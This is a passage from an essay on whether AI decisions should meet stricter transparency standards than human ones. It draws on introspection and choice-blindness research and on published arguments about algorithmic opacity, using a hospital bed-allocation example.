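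The best evidence on the other side is from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In three of their five studies, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers inferred the actual weights from the choices. For the average participant, the correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many people had simplified the task by considering only one attribute, but without them the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Observers who saw all of someone's choices described that person's method less accurately than the person did, so people seem to know something about how they choose that they don't learn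 from observing their own choices.

These results are compatible with the stocking study, because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people had in front of them, and an item's position was not one of those attributes. A member of the ethics committee probably knows whether she gave more weight to survival than to waiting time, but she may not know that her judgment also depended on whose file she opened first.

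### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence about moral judgments in particular comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. His story about Julie and Mark describes a brother and sister of college age who have protected sex while travelling abroad. Haidt and his colleagues wrote it so that nobody is harmed. In a study from 2000, an interviewer challenged the reasons that participants gave for their verdicts. At the start, 20 per cent said that what the siblings did was OK. By the end, the figure had risen only to 32 per cent, although the others had failed to justify their disapproval. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*, sticking to a moral judgment without being able to give a reason for it. He took it as evidence that moral judgments come from quick feelings and that people look for reasons afterwards.

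The finding has held up less well than its popularity suggests. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a page of lecture notes, notes that the 2000 study was never published. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) found that many participants didn't accept what the story stipulated. A participant who doubts that siblings could do this without damaging their relationship has a reason to disapprove, and an interviewer can't remove that reason by insisting that no damage occurred. Of the 14 people the study counted as having no such reason, only 3 disapproved. Some participants may also have used "not OK" to report what society thinks.

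There is some evidence for Haidt's view. He and Fredrik Bjorklund reported that distracting people with a task increased dumbfounding but left their verdicts unchanged, and a 2023 study by McHugh and others also found an effect of distraction. If distraction makes it harder to find reasons but doesn't change the verdict, the two may be partly separate. But dumbfounding may be confined to unusual cases. Uhlmann and Zhu found it more often when people had to justify condemning a harmless but offensive act than a harmful one, and less often when they had to justify a judgment about the character of the person who did it. It may therefore be less common in a committee deciding which of two patients gets a bed, since the committee has plenty of reasons to cite.

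Dumbfounding also gives the parity objection only limited support, because the objection needs judgments that are both opaque and justified. If someone keeps condemning Julie and Mark while accepting that they did no harm, and can think of no other reason, her judgment is opaque, but it is far from obvious that it is justified. The experienced doctor mentioned earlier, who senses that a patient is getting worse before the chart shows it, is a better example. However, events soon show whether the doctor was right, which they seldom do for a moral verdict.

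### Defending an opinion one did not hold

People can also give good reasons for a view they never took. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues that began this research. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph, and people explained why they had picked the face they had rejected.

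Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants rated general principles, and half rated statements on current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a lightly glued strip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering a new version of the page in which two of the statements they then had to discuss said the opposite of what they had rated. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail this way now seemed to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to.

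Most participants (69 per cent) missed at least one of the two reversals, and many of them argued coherently for the opposite of their original opinion. Participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even where they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals, though politically active people did better on the current issues than on the abstract principles.

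The basic effect appears robust, but its meaning is less clear. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used the method with political statements in Argentina. Unlike researchers in Sweden, they found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants were also less confident about the reversed answers, even when they hadn't noticed the reversal, so some trace of the original opinion must have survived. It is also reasonable for participants to trust their own pencil marks over their memory of how they filled in a form.

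The experiment shows that a fluent justification is poor evidence of what produced the verdict, in people as well as in language models. It doesn't show that the original ratings had no basis. A participant may have opposed surveillance for excellent reasons and then, a few minutes later, defended it with different ones. Premise 1 of the parity objection is therefore true in a limited form. People know a fair amount about how they weigh the considerations they attend to, but they often miss other influences and can't reliably tell when they are making up a reason.

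### Is it a double standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) use evidence of this kind to argue that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people don't meet. They quote a House of Lords committee that opposed using AI systems for decisions with a substantial impact on people's lives unless the systems could give "a full and satisfactory explanation". Nobody demands such an explanation from judges. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, even though that view may rest on little more than an impression.

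Zerilli and colleagues base their alternative on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires instead of by mechanisms. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her decision at least as well as a list of her brain states would. They think algorithms should give explanations at a similar level. A car insurer might tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. They argue that the standard should depend on how much is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. Müller similarly observes that people demand much more justification for legal decisions than for everyday ones.

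In research reported by Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that the double standard is so common because people wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that the weights are the wrong thing to ask for, since they would tell Ana's family no more than a brain scan of the committee would. But holding machines and people to the same standard need not mean a low standard. When a committee says that it chose Ben for his better chance of survival, we accept this because we presume it is true. If the minutes later showed that the committee had chosen him because of insurance, that would be a scandal, however sensible the stated reason was. People get away with plausible but false reasons because these are hard to detect, but such reasons are still unacceptable. Applying the same standard to a machine means asking whether its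 stated reason is true.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. One is when the explanation has to mention the system's design. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed on Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor gave an automatic system the wrong angle, and the system pushed the nose down. We could say that the system "believed" the plane was climbing, but investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. People can inspect and change a design but can't rewire a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think we are more responsible for what algorithms decide than for what other people decide.

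The other situation involves what they call *proper black boxes*. Suppose a network that looks for dogs in pictures relies on the quantity

*x*₁⁷ · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅ / *x*₂³,

where each *x* is the colour of a pixel. Nobody can say what belief about dogs this expresses, so nobody can explain the network's answer by its "beliefs". Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that until better methods exist, we have to explain such systems by their design.

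The Boeing example is mainly about risk. Engineers can use the design explanation to prevent the next crash, and it shows that the airline had less reason to rely on the system than it thought. The black-box example is closer to justification, because if a ranking of patients rested on such a quantity, its grounds would be hidden. But a design explanation is a poor substitute for those grounds. Ana's family could read the formula, with blood pressure and age in place of pixels, and still not know whether the hospital had treated her fairly. If that is the only explanation available, the hospital has a reason to use a different system or to decide on grounds of its own.

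Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people and AI systems are equally transparent, but thinks they differ in what their opacity hides. Human thinking evolved slowly and is much the same in everyone, so we know roughly what can go wrong with it. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. No person would decide to turn the universe into paper clips, a famous example of a disaster an AI might cause, and people are at least racist in predictable ways. An AI system might find new ways to be racist and to hide it.

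This seems right as a warning, although familiar opacity isn't always safe. Hospitals discriminated for a long time in ways anyone could have predicted. Hill's conclusion is also about classes of decision-makers. If opaque systems are more likely to go badly wrong, the doctor needs more evidence before she has warrant for relying on one. But once she has that evidence, the risk that some other system will do something monstrous isn't a reason against putting Ben first.

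### Do people have something that machines lack?

One obvious candidate for the difference between human and machine judgment is that people share a way of life. If a neighbour says that it is rude to practise the drums at night, I can guess her reasons, because I also need sleep. I can't guess why Delphi classified drumming as rude from 12:30pm. When a committee member ranks two patients, we can assume that she noticed their pain, age and fear of dying, and that no mixture of blood oxygen, long notes and weekday admission determined her ranking. This gives people some justification for trusting her and makes it more likely that her judgment had a basis.

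But the guesses can be wrong in the same way as her own account. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Participants persistently denied that the presence of others had affected them, and outsiders who heard a description of the experiments also predicted that it would make no difference. So a shared way of life helps us see the considerations people ordinarily weigh, but we can overlook the same influences they do.

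Another difference is that a person can answer questions, change her mind and take responsibility. Some philosophers add that giving a reason is partly a commitment. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience can expect criticism if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, so she has a motive to make her reason true from then on. Experiments on choice blindness provide some support for this. In a follow-up study, people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it when they saw the pair again. In another, Strandberg and others led people to believe they had given the opposite of their real answer to a political question, and their attitudes were still changed a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

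The commitment makes a person's future decisions easier to predict and can give them a basis, but it can't give one to a decision she has already made. If the committee chose Ben for his insurance and then sincerely said it chose him for his chance of survival, its next ranking may be better, but Ana has still lost the bed for a bad reason. Software that explains another model's verdicts has no such effect on the model, so a false explanation stays false until somebody corrects it.

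Zerilli and colleagues doubt that responsibility justifies a higher standard of transparency. They say that penalties keep people honest, and that machines don't need penalties because they have no motive to misbehave. But people want answerability as well as good behaviour. Ana's family want someone who owes them an answer and has the authority to change the decision, and a machine can't be that person. The comparison here therefore depends on whether someone takes responsibility for the decision. The hospital can ensure this by having a doctor who has read both files, and so has given Ana the consideration she is due, adopt the decision as her own.

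A shared system can spread one bias to every hospital that uses it, whereas separate committees can differ. Suppose that 100 hospitals each have their own committee, and that each committee independently has a one in ten chance of favouring insured patients. We should expect about ten unfair hospitals. If the hospitals all use one system with the same one in ten chance of bias, the expected number is still ten, but either all 100 hospitals will be unfair or none will. An uninsured patient whom one committee turns away can try another hospital, but with a shared system she may meet the same bias everywhere.

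Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, so any decision-maker with a wide reach should meet a high standard, whether human or machine. I think this is correct, and it shows that repetition matters because it increases risk. That risk gives regulators a strong reason to test a system before 100 hospitals buy it, but it doesn't make the ranking of Ana and Ben any less justified than if a single hospital had used the system once. A bias that recurs in thousands of decisions is also easier to detect than one that a committee shows twice a year.

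The remaining difference favours the machine, because engineers can swap the insurance entries in Ana's and Ben's files and run the system again in seconds. Committee members shown the altered files would remember the originals and probably guess the purpose of the test. Psychologists avoid this problem by showing different versions to different people, which reveals what influences a group but not what decided one person's verdict. Morris and colleagues did recover how individuals chose, but they needed 100 choices from each person. No experiment could settle whether insurance changed the committee's only decision about Ana. In this respect, her family could learn more about a machine's grounds than about a person's, if the firm allows the test and somebody thinks of the right entry to change.

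This bears on warrant, and it also answers a remark by Zerilli and colleagues. They allow that a double standard could be fair where algorithms can do much better than people, but say that, to their knowledge, nobody has claimed that algorithms can do so on transparency. Günther and Kasirzadeh do claim it, and argue that anyone who makes decisions with serious consequences has a default reason to make them as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. The hospital can swap the entries in a few minutes. If it doesn't, Ana's family have a complaint against it that they would not have against a committee whose members can't forget the first version of the files.
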